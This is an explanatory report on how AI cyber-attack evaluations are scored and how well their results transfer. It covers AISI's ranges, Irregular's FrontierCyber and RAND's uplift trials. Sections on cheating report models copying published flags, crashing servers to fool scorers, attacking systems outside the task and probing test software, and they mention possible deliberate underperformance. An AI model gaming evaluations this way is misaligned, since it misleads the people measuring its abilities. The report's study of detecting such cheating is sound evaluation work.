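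Converting a time horizon directly into a date when a model will finish a range would be misleading, as the results on "The Last Ones" show. An expert would need 20 hours for that range. A horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 that doubled every 4.7 months would reach 20 hours after 29 months, in early 2028, but Mythos Preview finished the range in April 2026. The trend wasn't necessarily wrong by two years, because the horizon required 80% success with 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million.

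Models that are equally good at narrow tasks can also perform differently on cyber ranges. In AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but performed more like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The difference is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that doubling the time horizon improves performance on whole attacks by a fixed amount.

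As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time. AISI's latest evidence of rapid progress comes from the Zero Energy tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that, after those tests, AISI called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token limit used for AISI's 4.7-month estimate, so a test with that limit would probably have recorded a failure.

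The Zero Energy results aren't enough to calculate a new doubling time. They show a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on that network, but they don't measure it in human hours. AISI would need ranges of several lengths, with reliable human completion times, that models still sometimes fail.

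## Can a score be wrong about what the model can do?

A score can be wrong because testers normally treat a recovered flag as proof that the model carried out the attack, and a missing flag as a sign that it couldn't. The score is too high if the model got the flag some other way, and too low if something in the test stopped a capable model.

### Errors that make a score too high

A score can overstate a model's skill if the model takes a forbidden shortcut, uses a published solution, or benefits from a fault that makes the task easier than intended. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found all three in records of its past evaluations. On Cybench, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes searched the web for a published walkthrough and copied the flag from it. Agents also found a Cybench flag in a configuration file they could open. On CVE-Bench, where the model has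 to exploit a known flaw in a server, some models overloaded the server instead. The automatic scorer accepted this because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's attempts on Cybench and at least 4.8% of its attempts on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

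A stricter standard of proof puts many more solves in doubt. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 public CTF challenges. They used AI judges to find the step, if any, at which the model first attacked the target, then checked whether the flag appeared before or after it. Of the 1,056 flags that models recovered, 72.9% followed an attack. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning and a person confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

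When Milner and colleagues counted only the flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%. This probably overcorrects, because a model that solves a cipher by reasoning has still solved it. Most of the excluded flags came from badly designed puzzles. In 151 cases the challenge exposed the flag, while only 17 cases involved a remembered or looked-up answer. The share of flags excluded varied widely between benchmarks, from 9% on CTFTiny to 31% on Cybench, but hardly at all between models.

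Remembered solutions are a form of contamination, which means that the model got information about the answers other than by using the skill being tested. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for contamination by testing three older models on 180 puzzles from past competitions and on five competitions that were still running. The models solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. Memory could explain the difference, but the new puzzles may also have been harder.

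Lee and colleagues therefore ran two of the models on the old puzzles again and told them not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of this drop to contamination, but a change this large in either direction would happen by chance about one time in ten, and the instruction might also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. There is clearer evidence that looking up answers can raise scores. Giving an agent web search raised its success rate from 12.6% to 24.1%, and its records contained 63 cases where it copied a flag directly from an outside source.

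### Errors that make a score too low

Refusals lower a score, and testers avoid most of them by switching off the model's safeguards. Broken tasks are harder to notice, because a model gets the same result for failing an impossible task as for failing a difficult one. Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 of the 210 puzzles in the benchmark they used, including 14 with missing or incomplete files.

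A broken task can also produce a false success. In one attempt that Milner and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. An ordinary scorer would record a success and a strict one would record a failure, but the attempt isn't evidence of whether the model could have attacked the website.

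Rules can also be so strict that a score understates what a model can do. CAISI once told models not to look up more information about the flaws in CVE-Bench, although a human researcher would normally download the software's source code and study it. Missing tools and small token budgets have a similar effect. A model could also perform badly on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested, and nobody could tell from its score alone.

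### AISI's study of cheating

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models break the rules in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules explicitly prohibit, to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat.

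An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions, and marked any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples people identified by hand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates for the five models.

| Model | Share of attempts in which the model tried to cheat |
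|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If it caught only 80% of cases, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%. False alarms would inflate the rates, so they are lower bounds only if few false alarms remain.

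The rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so subtracting 14 percentage points from GPT-5.4's score would not correct it. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It thinks how developers train a model matters more. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five, yet it was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". More frequent cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in scores, although a more capable model might succeed more often when it does cheat. The small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. If AISI gave every model 475 attempts, GPT-5.4 cheated in only seven more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

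Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One model was especially persistent on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and its efforts set off a security alert.

### How one scoring decision changed a result

After detecting cheating, the tester still has to decide how to count it. Suppose that in ten attempts at a task, a model solves it within the rules twice, fails three times, and gets the answer by cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards those five attempts, the rate is 40%.

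This choice had a very large effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in all three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | too long to measure reliably |

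The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the difference equals more than 18 months of progress, and it comes entirely from a scoring decision.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The remaining attempts may be unrepresentative, because models may cheat more on tasks they find hard. Counting cheating as success measures something other than the ability to do the task.

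METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, which makes a horizon of 270 hours implausible.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold, while AISI found a slightly higher rate for GPT-5.4 than for Sol. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate, like a completion rate, therefore describes a model in a particular test.

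### Is a shortcut evidence of offensive skill?

A model that takes a shortcut by breaking into the wrong computer still shows that it can break into computers. Some of the shortcuts in AISI's study involved attacking other systems or gaining wider rights on them, which are skills that cyber tests are meant to measure. Real attackers also ignore rules and look for the easiest way in. For example, if the design server at Brackwell Pumps were well protected but someone had left a copy of the designs in an open folder, an attacker would take the copy.

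But many shortcuts depend on things that exist only in a test. Brackwell's network has no scoring program to trick, and nobody has published a walkthrough of it. If a model crashes a server when the task is to exploit a particular flaw, that doesn't show it could exploit the flaw. The crash might help an attacker who wanted to stop Brackwell's production line, but not one who wanted to steal the designs.

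Web search is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues point out that human players usually begin a CTF by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases, and nobody considers this cheating. CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the real situation the test imitates. By that standard, reading about a type of flaw is legitimate but copying the solution to the exact puzzle is not.

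Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, similarly argue that prior access to information is a problem only when the model gets its score through something other than the claimed ability. They also recommend recording different kinds of rule-breaking separately. If a model attacked a system outside the task, a tester could mark the task as failed and report the attack as a separate finding. This would keep scores comparable between models without ignoring evidence of offensive skill. The finding would still be hard to interpret, because nobody had rated how hard that system was to attack.

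### What the checks can miss

Testers can look for cheating by reading the transcript of each attempt, usually with AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving each transcript to three models, along with the intended solution and examples of what to look for. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI treated an average of 5 or more as a detection. People then checked the cases where cheating had apparently worked. Similar tools can find errors that make a score too low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes one scanner for refusals and another for commands that failed because a necessary program was not installed.

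Simple searches for suspicious commands don't work well. When Milner and colleagues tried a keyword detector, it marked 28% of the flags that followed an attack as suspicious and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command may be part of a real analysis or may just display an exposed flag, depending on what came before it.

A remembered answer is particularly hard to detect, because the model may submit it without taking any suspicious action. The model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal cheating. In AISI's study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

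Canary strings are unique pieces of text that testers place where a model should not be able to see them. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains how Irregular uses them in its FrontierCyber benchmark. For example, Irregular installs an app with an unusual name on a phone. A model attacking through the phone's browser should have no way to learn that name, so if it appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions. The canary doesn't show how the model did this, and it won't detect a successful attack that never reaches the marked information.

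Private tasks prevent a model from memorising the exact puzzle, but Angulo and colleagues argue that this is only one of five ways contamination can occur. A model may have read the public report the designers based the task on, or learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may also know many puzzles with the same structure, or find the answer during the test.

New tasks help with some of these problems, but only until the flaws they rely on become public. After that, a task that tested whether a model could discover a flaw tests whether it can use a known one. Changing the names in an old task doesn't remove what the model has learned about the method of attack. Angulo and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model relies on familiar patterns by changing details that should not affect the difficulty and comparing the scores. Familiarity with common attacks also helps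 real attackers, so it invalidates a score only if the tester claims to be measuring the ability to invent new attacks.

Disconnecting a test from the internet protects outsiders and prevents the model from looking up solutions. But it doesn't stop the model from using solutions it remembers or flags left inside the test environment, which were by far the largest source of unsupported flags in Milner and colleagues' study. As a compromise, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows software installation and access to a short list of approved websites in cyber tests.

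Experts can check whether a task is solvable, whether the intended solution works and whether the automated judges are right. Security researchers who re-examined 92 attempts from Milner and colleagues' study agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a model had carried out an attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not demonstrated one. But experts can overlook faults in the test itself, such as the setup error in Zero Energy.

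## Do the results hold on hardened, defended and real systems?

"The Last Ones" imitates what AISI calls a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with "weak security posture", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A month later, AISI said its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended enterprise systems, as Help Net Security reported. Testers have since tried models against stronger networks, real products and live defenders, mostly in separate tests.

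### What the early ranges left out

An agent on a range without active defenders can make as many mistakes as its token budget allows. At Brackwell Pumps, forty failed logins from one laptop at three in the morning might prompt someone to disconnect it. Even a small chance of being stopped at each step adds up over a long attack. If a defender had a 2% chance of stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, the attack would get through all of them about 52% of the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), and a model that finishes 60% of undefended attempts would finish about 31%. With a 5% chance per step, it would finish about 12%. The real drop could be larger, because each time an agent retries after a failure, the defender gets another chance to notice it.

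Defensive tools would change which steps are hard. Security software on a company laptop may block well-known hacking programs, so an agent would have to write its own or do without. The early ranges also didn't penalise agents for setting off alarms, so agents had no reason to work quietly. A model that was noisy on such a range might work more slowly and carefully if the tester ended each attempt at the first alarm.

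The ranges had no real users, which could have made them harder or easier. Employees help an attacker when they open fake invoices or leave passwords in shared documents, but they also notice when a laptop behaves oddly. Cloud services could also raise or lower a score. If an outside provider checked the logins at Brackwell, an attacker could not take over the login server by breaking into the company's own machines, but a stolen login might work from anywhere. A model that is good at attacking office servers may not be good at attacking cloud accounts.

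### The Zero Energy test

AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build and has no planted route. It uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. Help Net Security reports that the range has three forests, which are separately administered sets of accounts and computers. They cover the fictional company's corporate, management, and research and development systems. If Brackwell were arranged this way, an administrator of the office computers would have no automatic rights over the design server.

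The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Each computer also runs endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity and tries to block it.

The models started on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no login details for any of its domains. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) for the domain's built-in Administrator account.

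Zero Energy's designers didn't plant a route through the range, so they had no assurance that anyone could solve it. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Failure on such a range is hard to interpret because the range might be impossible, but success is stronger evidence of a model's ability than usual because the model can't have followed clues the designers left.

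| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The 95% Wilson intervals extend down to 76% for 12 successes out of 12 and 74% for 11 out of 11, so the test can't show which of the two Astra models is more reliable. The newer model was clearly faster and cheaper. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

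The models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Its technical report says that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Part of the change could come from the range, because a planted route may give a model less reason to do original research. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network suggests that the models had changed as well.

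AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. Engadget reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. But AISI's prediction was about the range as designed, and the models attacked an easier version.

### Why the range was easier than planned

AISI intended the models to begin by taking over machines at the outer edge of the network, but a fault in the range's router let them connect from their own machine to protected internal services, including the domain controllers, the servers that check logins. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had not caught the fault. AISI describes the models' position as "assumed compromise", meaning they started roughly where an intruder would be after breaking in.

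The models still had to get from there to control of the research domain without any login details, so the fault alone doesn't account for their success. But because of the fault, AISI has not shown that the models could enter such a network from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, as AISI's description suggests, the fault also can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol did not.

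Nobody planted a route, so any route the models found had to consist of mistakes or flaws the designers had overlooked. The result therefore applies to real companies only to the extent that their networks contain similar mistakes. The router fault is some evidence that they do, since AISI's specialists missed it despite months of work on a small network.

Other conditions of the test could also have affected the models' success, in both directions.

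| Condition | Likely effect on the models' task |
|---|---|
| No security team, and no person or AI to respond to alerts | easier |
| Windows virtualisation-based security turned off | easier, if it would have blocked part of the route |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | easier, if the models used flaws fixed since then |
| Small network with few machines to search | easier |
| No old or forgotten systems | harder |
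| No internet access | harder |
| No cloud services or real users | could be either |

Virtualisation-based security keeps sensitive parts of Windows in an isolated area of the computer. It includes Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. AISI turned it off because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the systems were missing at least two months of updates.

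AISI notes that a network with no cloud services is unusual today, because most organisations use cloud systems to manage logins and security. The goal was also narrow, since an attacker at Brackwell who had an administrator's password hash would still have to find the product designs and copy them out without being stopped.

These conditions complicate AISI's description of its results as a conservative estimate. The estimate is conservative in that the models might well do better with a larger budget, a better scaffold or help from a person. But they might do worse on the version of Zero Energy that AISI meant to build, with the router fixed and Credential Guard turned on.

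Haigh, of the NCSC, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This judgement combines the test result with the NCSC's experience of real organisations. Nobody has measured what share of networks the models could compromise, and it could be small.

### FrontierCyber and real products

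Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on products that people already buy or download, which avoids the question of whether a simulated network is realistic. The targets include phones, hosted software services, live networks, databases such as PostgreSQL and MongoDB, and the video-processing program FFmpeg. Irregular plants no flaws. It gives the model a starting point and a goal that the testers can check, but no hints about where to look. Some challenges use older versions of a product with known flaws, to test whether a model can turn published information into a working attack.

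Nobody can be sure in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether a solution exists. According to Help Net Security, Irregular estimates the difficulty from how strong the product's defences are, how many steps a working attack would probably need, how much of the code the model can see, and how often people have found flaws in the product. Irregular then assigns the challenge to one of four bands. It ran both models on the same version of the benchmark.

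| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor, but still failed 140 of them. Predicted difficulty did not match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the overall increase is more informative than the score in any one difficulty band.

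GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenges, but there are too few of them to rule out a small chance of success on each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and no more than 17% of any band, so the three lower bands must hold roughly 200 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 for Elite. If there are 25, a model with a 39% chance of solving each one would almost certainly solve several, so the Elite challenges must be much harder for GPT-6 Astra than the Hard ones. But a model with a 5% chance at each would still fail all 25 about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). An attacker with many targets to choose from might find even a 5% chance worthwhile.

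### How FrontierCyber scores partial progress

A model that fails a FrontierCyber challenge may still have found a serious flaw. Irregular therefore gives credit for finding a genuine flaw, building part of an attack, gaining a usable way in or reaching a helpful intermediate point. For example, the goal might be to read a private message on a phone, starting from a web page. A model that escapes the browser's restrictions but can't open the message fails the challenge, even though it has broken through one of the phone's main barriers.

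Irregular detects such progress by placing markers in the system, including files, database entries and the unusually named apps described earlier. Software confirms the clear cases, such as a recovered flag. Human experts judge cases that need interpretation, and an AI grader reads the transcripts and compares them with examples that experts have graded.

Partial scores can show improvement before a model fully solves any challenge, which is especially useful in the Elite band. They are a weaker sign of danger than full solves, because finding a real flaw may not lead to a successful attack. The totals of 86 and 34 count only solved challenges.

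Real products also change between tests, as companies fix some flaws and others become public. Irregular records the exact software versions, settings, goals and scoring rules in a dated snapshot, and treats scores as comparable only within the same snapshot. A model that scores higher in September than another did in June may have faced easier challenges.

### What GPT-6 Astra found

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws the product's maker does not yet know about. Irregular is reporting them to the makers and has withheld the technical details. The three cases Irregular has published differ in how much they would help an attacker.

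The most serious concerned a widely used open-source database. The model built an attack that could run commands with the database program's permissions and access its data. It worked on several release lines, including the latest version at the time. An attacker would need network access to the server, which at Brackwell might mean a foothold on an office computer.

In a common browser, the model found a flaw that let it run its own code inside the affected part of the program. But Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer. The model would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox in a normally configured browser. In the third case, on an up-to-date phone, the flaw let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. An attacker would first have to get such an app onto the phone.

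The browser challenge has one layer of the browser switched off, which makes it an exception to Help Net Security's description of FrontierCyber, which says that every target keeps its real defences. Breaking one layer of a current browser while another is off shows a very different ability from breaking the whole browser, so readers need to know a challenge's settings as well as the product's name.

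### What "hardened" means

AISI concluded that the Astra models can compromise a hardened network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right because AISI and Irregular used "hardened" to describe different things.

AISI used "hardened" for a company network with stronger controls than its earlier ranges, although some common protections were off. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but the browser case and the Elite results suggest it means real products with all their layers of protection working.

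A model that fails against every fully hardened product could still take over a network built from them. Brackwell might run a database that no model can break, but an attacker could still reach the data if an administrator reused a password or misconfigured a router. The attacker can choose among many machines and settings, and needs only one combination that works. A well-protected phone or browser gives the attacker fewer options.

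A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level either through new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems". FrontierCyber provides evidence mainly about finding flaws, and Zero Energy about carrying out an attack from start to finish. Either condition is enough, so failure on Elite challenges would not keep a model below Critical. Whether a small simulated network with some protections turned off counts as a hardened target is a matter of judgement.

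A hardened network may also be less realistic than a weaker one. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on an AI system for defending networks, describes two ranges that combine an office network with industrial equipment. Both include a fault in the system that issues digital certificates, because SpecterOps has documented the same fault in most of the real corporate certificate systems it covers. A model that succeeds on such a range has not beaten strong security, but its result may be a better guide to how it would do against an average company than a result on Zero Energy would be.

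### Tests with AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested attacking agents against active defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two ranges, one modelled on a company and one on military infrastructure, and imitated one of five known state-linked hacking groups in each run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller security model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. Covering every combination of group, range and defender took 20 runs.

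The defending agent had a 30-minute head start, which it used to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and check machine settings. It then watched alerts and logs, and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services when it detected signs of an attack. Each run lasted about six hours in total. Balassone and colleagues counted the network as compromised if the attacker gained control of a domain or spread to at least three computers.

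The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs. In eight, it took over the defender's device-management software and used it to control machines. On the military network, each run ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The outcome was the same whichever hacking group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended.

The results therefore depended on the network, and it isn't clear how much the defender contributed. Earlier work by the same research group found that an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company range completely and about 48 hours for the military one. The attackers in the new study had about 5.5 hours, so even with no defender they should win on the company network and run out of time on the military one.

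Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers on the military network stopped trying new approaches and began repeating the same scans. The researchers also counted less than a complete takeover as a compromise, so 48 hours is not an exact comparison. Undefended runs with the same time limit would separate the defender's effect from the network's.

The earlier work did include undefended runs, and found that an AI defender reduced the attacker's success rate by 0–55%, depending on the setup. If this is a proportional reduction, an attacker that succeeded in 60% of undefended attempts would succeed in 27–60% of defended ones. This range is too wide to adjust an undefended test's score for the effect of a defender. Opus 4.6 also never finished "The Last Ones" in AISI's tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the Astra models would perform.

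GPT-6 Astra had a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, which includes reactive monitoring tools. This is some evidence that such defences don't reliably stop the model, but an automatic tool can't investigate an intrusion as a security team would. In 2025, AISI's Ghanem listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of CTFs, and AISI intended its ranges to include defensive tools. Zero Energy has such tools, but nobody acts on their alerts. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had published no post about a range with live defenders.

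### Stealth and speed

Irregular's short tests include a set on evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on this set, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the other two short sets. It solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both be evasion challenges.

The models therefore seem to have improved most at the skills needed on undefended ranges. If so, rising scores on those ranges overstate progress against companies that watch their networks. The evidence is limited, because the suite has only 22 challenges and one or two could change the evasion average considerably. The Astra models also got past Zero Energy's endpoint protection in every completed run, though the router fault may have let them do much of the work from their own machine, which wasn't running such software.

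An attacker may not need stealth if the attack is over before anyone responds. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) says that the AI attack tools now in use generally give up stealth for speed, and that some intrusions go from first foothold to data theft in minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. However, Ireland's national cyber security centre expects fast, methodical tools to run into decoys set by defenders to catch intruders.

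Speed would have helped much less on Zero Energy, where even the fastest run took more than five hours. A team that needed an hour to decide would have had time to act if it noticed the attack early. Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection only helps if defenders react in time. He also says the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

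Real security teams vary widely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent red teams, authorised attackers who test an organisation's security, against two operators of critical infrastructure. The teams gained domain-level control at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Testing a model only on a range with an excellent defender would underestimate what it could do to an organisation that detects nothing, so testers would need to run the same attack against defenders of different quality.

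## How much would a high-scoring model help an attacker?

A cyber range measures autonomy, which is how far a model gets when it attacks alone. The danger to a company like Brackwell Pumps also depends on uplift, which is how much better or more cheaply an attacker can work with the model than without it. Testers need human participants to measure uplift, because they have to find out what the same attacker could have done without the model.

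Suppose a model finishes 30% of its attempts at a network on its own. Three people of different skill then attack the same network, with these invented results:

| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Competent attacker | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Expert | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The novice can only start the model and wait, so their success rate matches the model's. The competent attacker gains more, because they can fix some of the model's mistakes and the model supplies knowledge they lack. The expert succeeds only slightly more often than they would alone, although the model might cut the work from twenty hours to three. A score of 30% on a cyber range equals the increase in the novice's success rate, but understates the competent attacker's increase and overstates the expert's.

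Outside the cyber range, even the novice would probably gain less than 30 points, because they would have to get into the network first and would face safeguards that testers usually switch off. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy could help a human attacker.

### RAND's trial with human participants

AISI commissioned a study of uplift from RAND, a US research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security, and they attempted three attack chains. About half could use leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest could not use AI models.

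Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

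The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn novices into capable attackers, but a trial of this size could have missed a smaller, still useful amount of help. If all 157 people had attempted one task and about half had succeeded, the two groups' success rates would have had to differ by about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A comparison among novices alone would have needed a larger difference.

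AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to keep going, without making them much better at every later step. Safeguards also led to refusals for half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

### The same challenges with agents

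RAND then gave the challenges to newer models working as agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

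Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not carry out in 2025. They think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

The agents' success is strong evidence of autonomy, but the conclusion about novices is an inference, because no novices took part in the second study. RAND's researchers, who knew what a working setup looked like, wrote the prompts. Both the models and the way of using them also changed between the two studies. A person with a chatbot has to run each command, recognise when it has failed and know what to ask next, while an agent does all of this itself. To find out how much the newer models contributed, RAND would have to run the 2025 models as agents too.

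One agent also built on a different model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit half-repaired systems in the same way. In testing, anything left over from an earlier attempt can make the next one look cheaper than it would be on a clean system.

Other evidence suggests that weaker attackers gain most. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, 73% of participating AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled or motivated from the start. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*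 (2026) describes a criminal case.

However, leaving the work to the model has its own risks, including invented conclusions and misused tools (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026).

Sperisen and colleagues argue that CTFs may be close to saturation and that ranges of passive, vulnerable machines may soon follow. They call for tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, though they acknowledge that these tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Tests of offence alone also don't measure how much AI helps defenders, which could cancel some of the attacker's gain.

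### ARTEMIS and the university network

Before the range results of 2026, the most realistic comparison of AI agents and people took place on a working university network of about 8,000 computers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals and several AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in that network. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers scored the agents on their first ten hours.

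One of the agents was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. Each finding earned points for its technical difficulty and the damage it could do.

| Tester | Valid findings | Total score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
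| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | – |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | – |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost about as much per hour as an average American penetration tester earns. The paper's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour alongside this result, but that was the cost of the GPT-5 version, which beat only five of the professionals.

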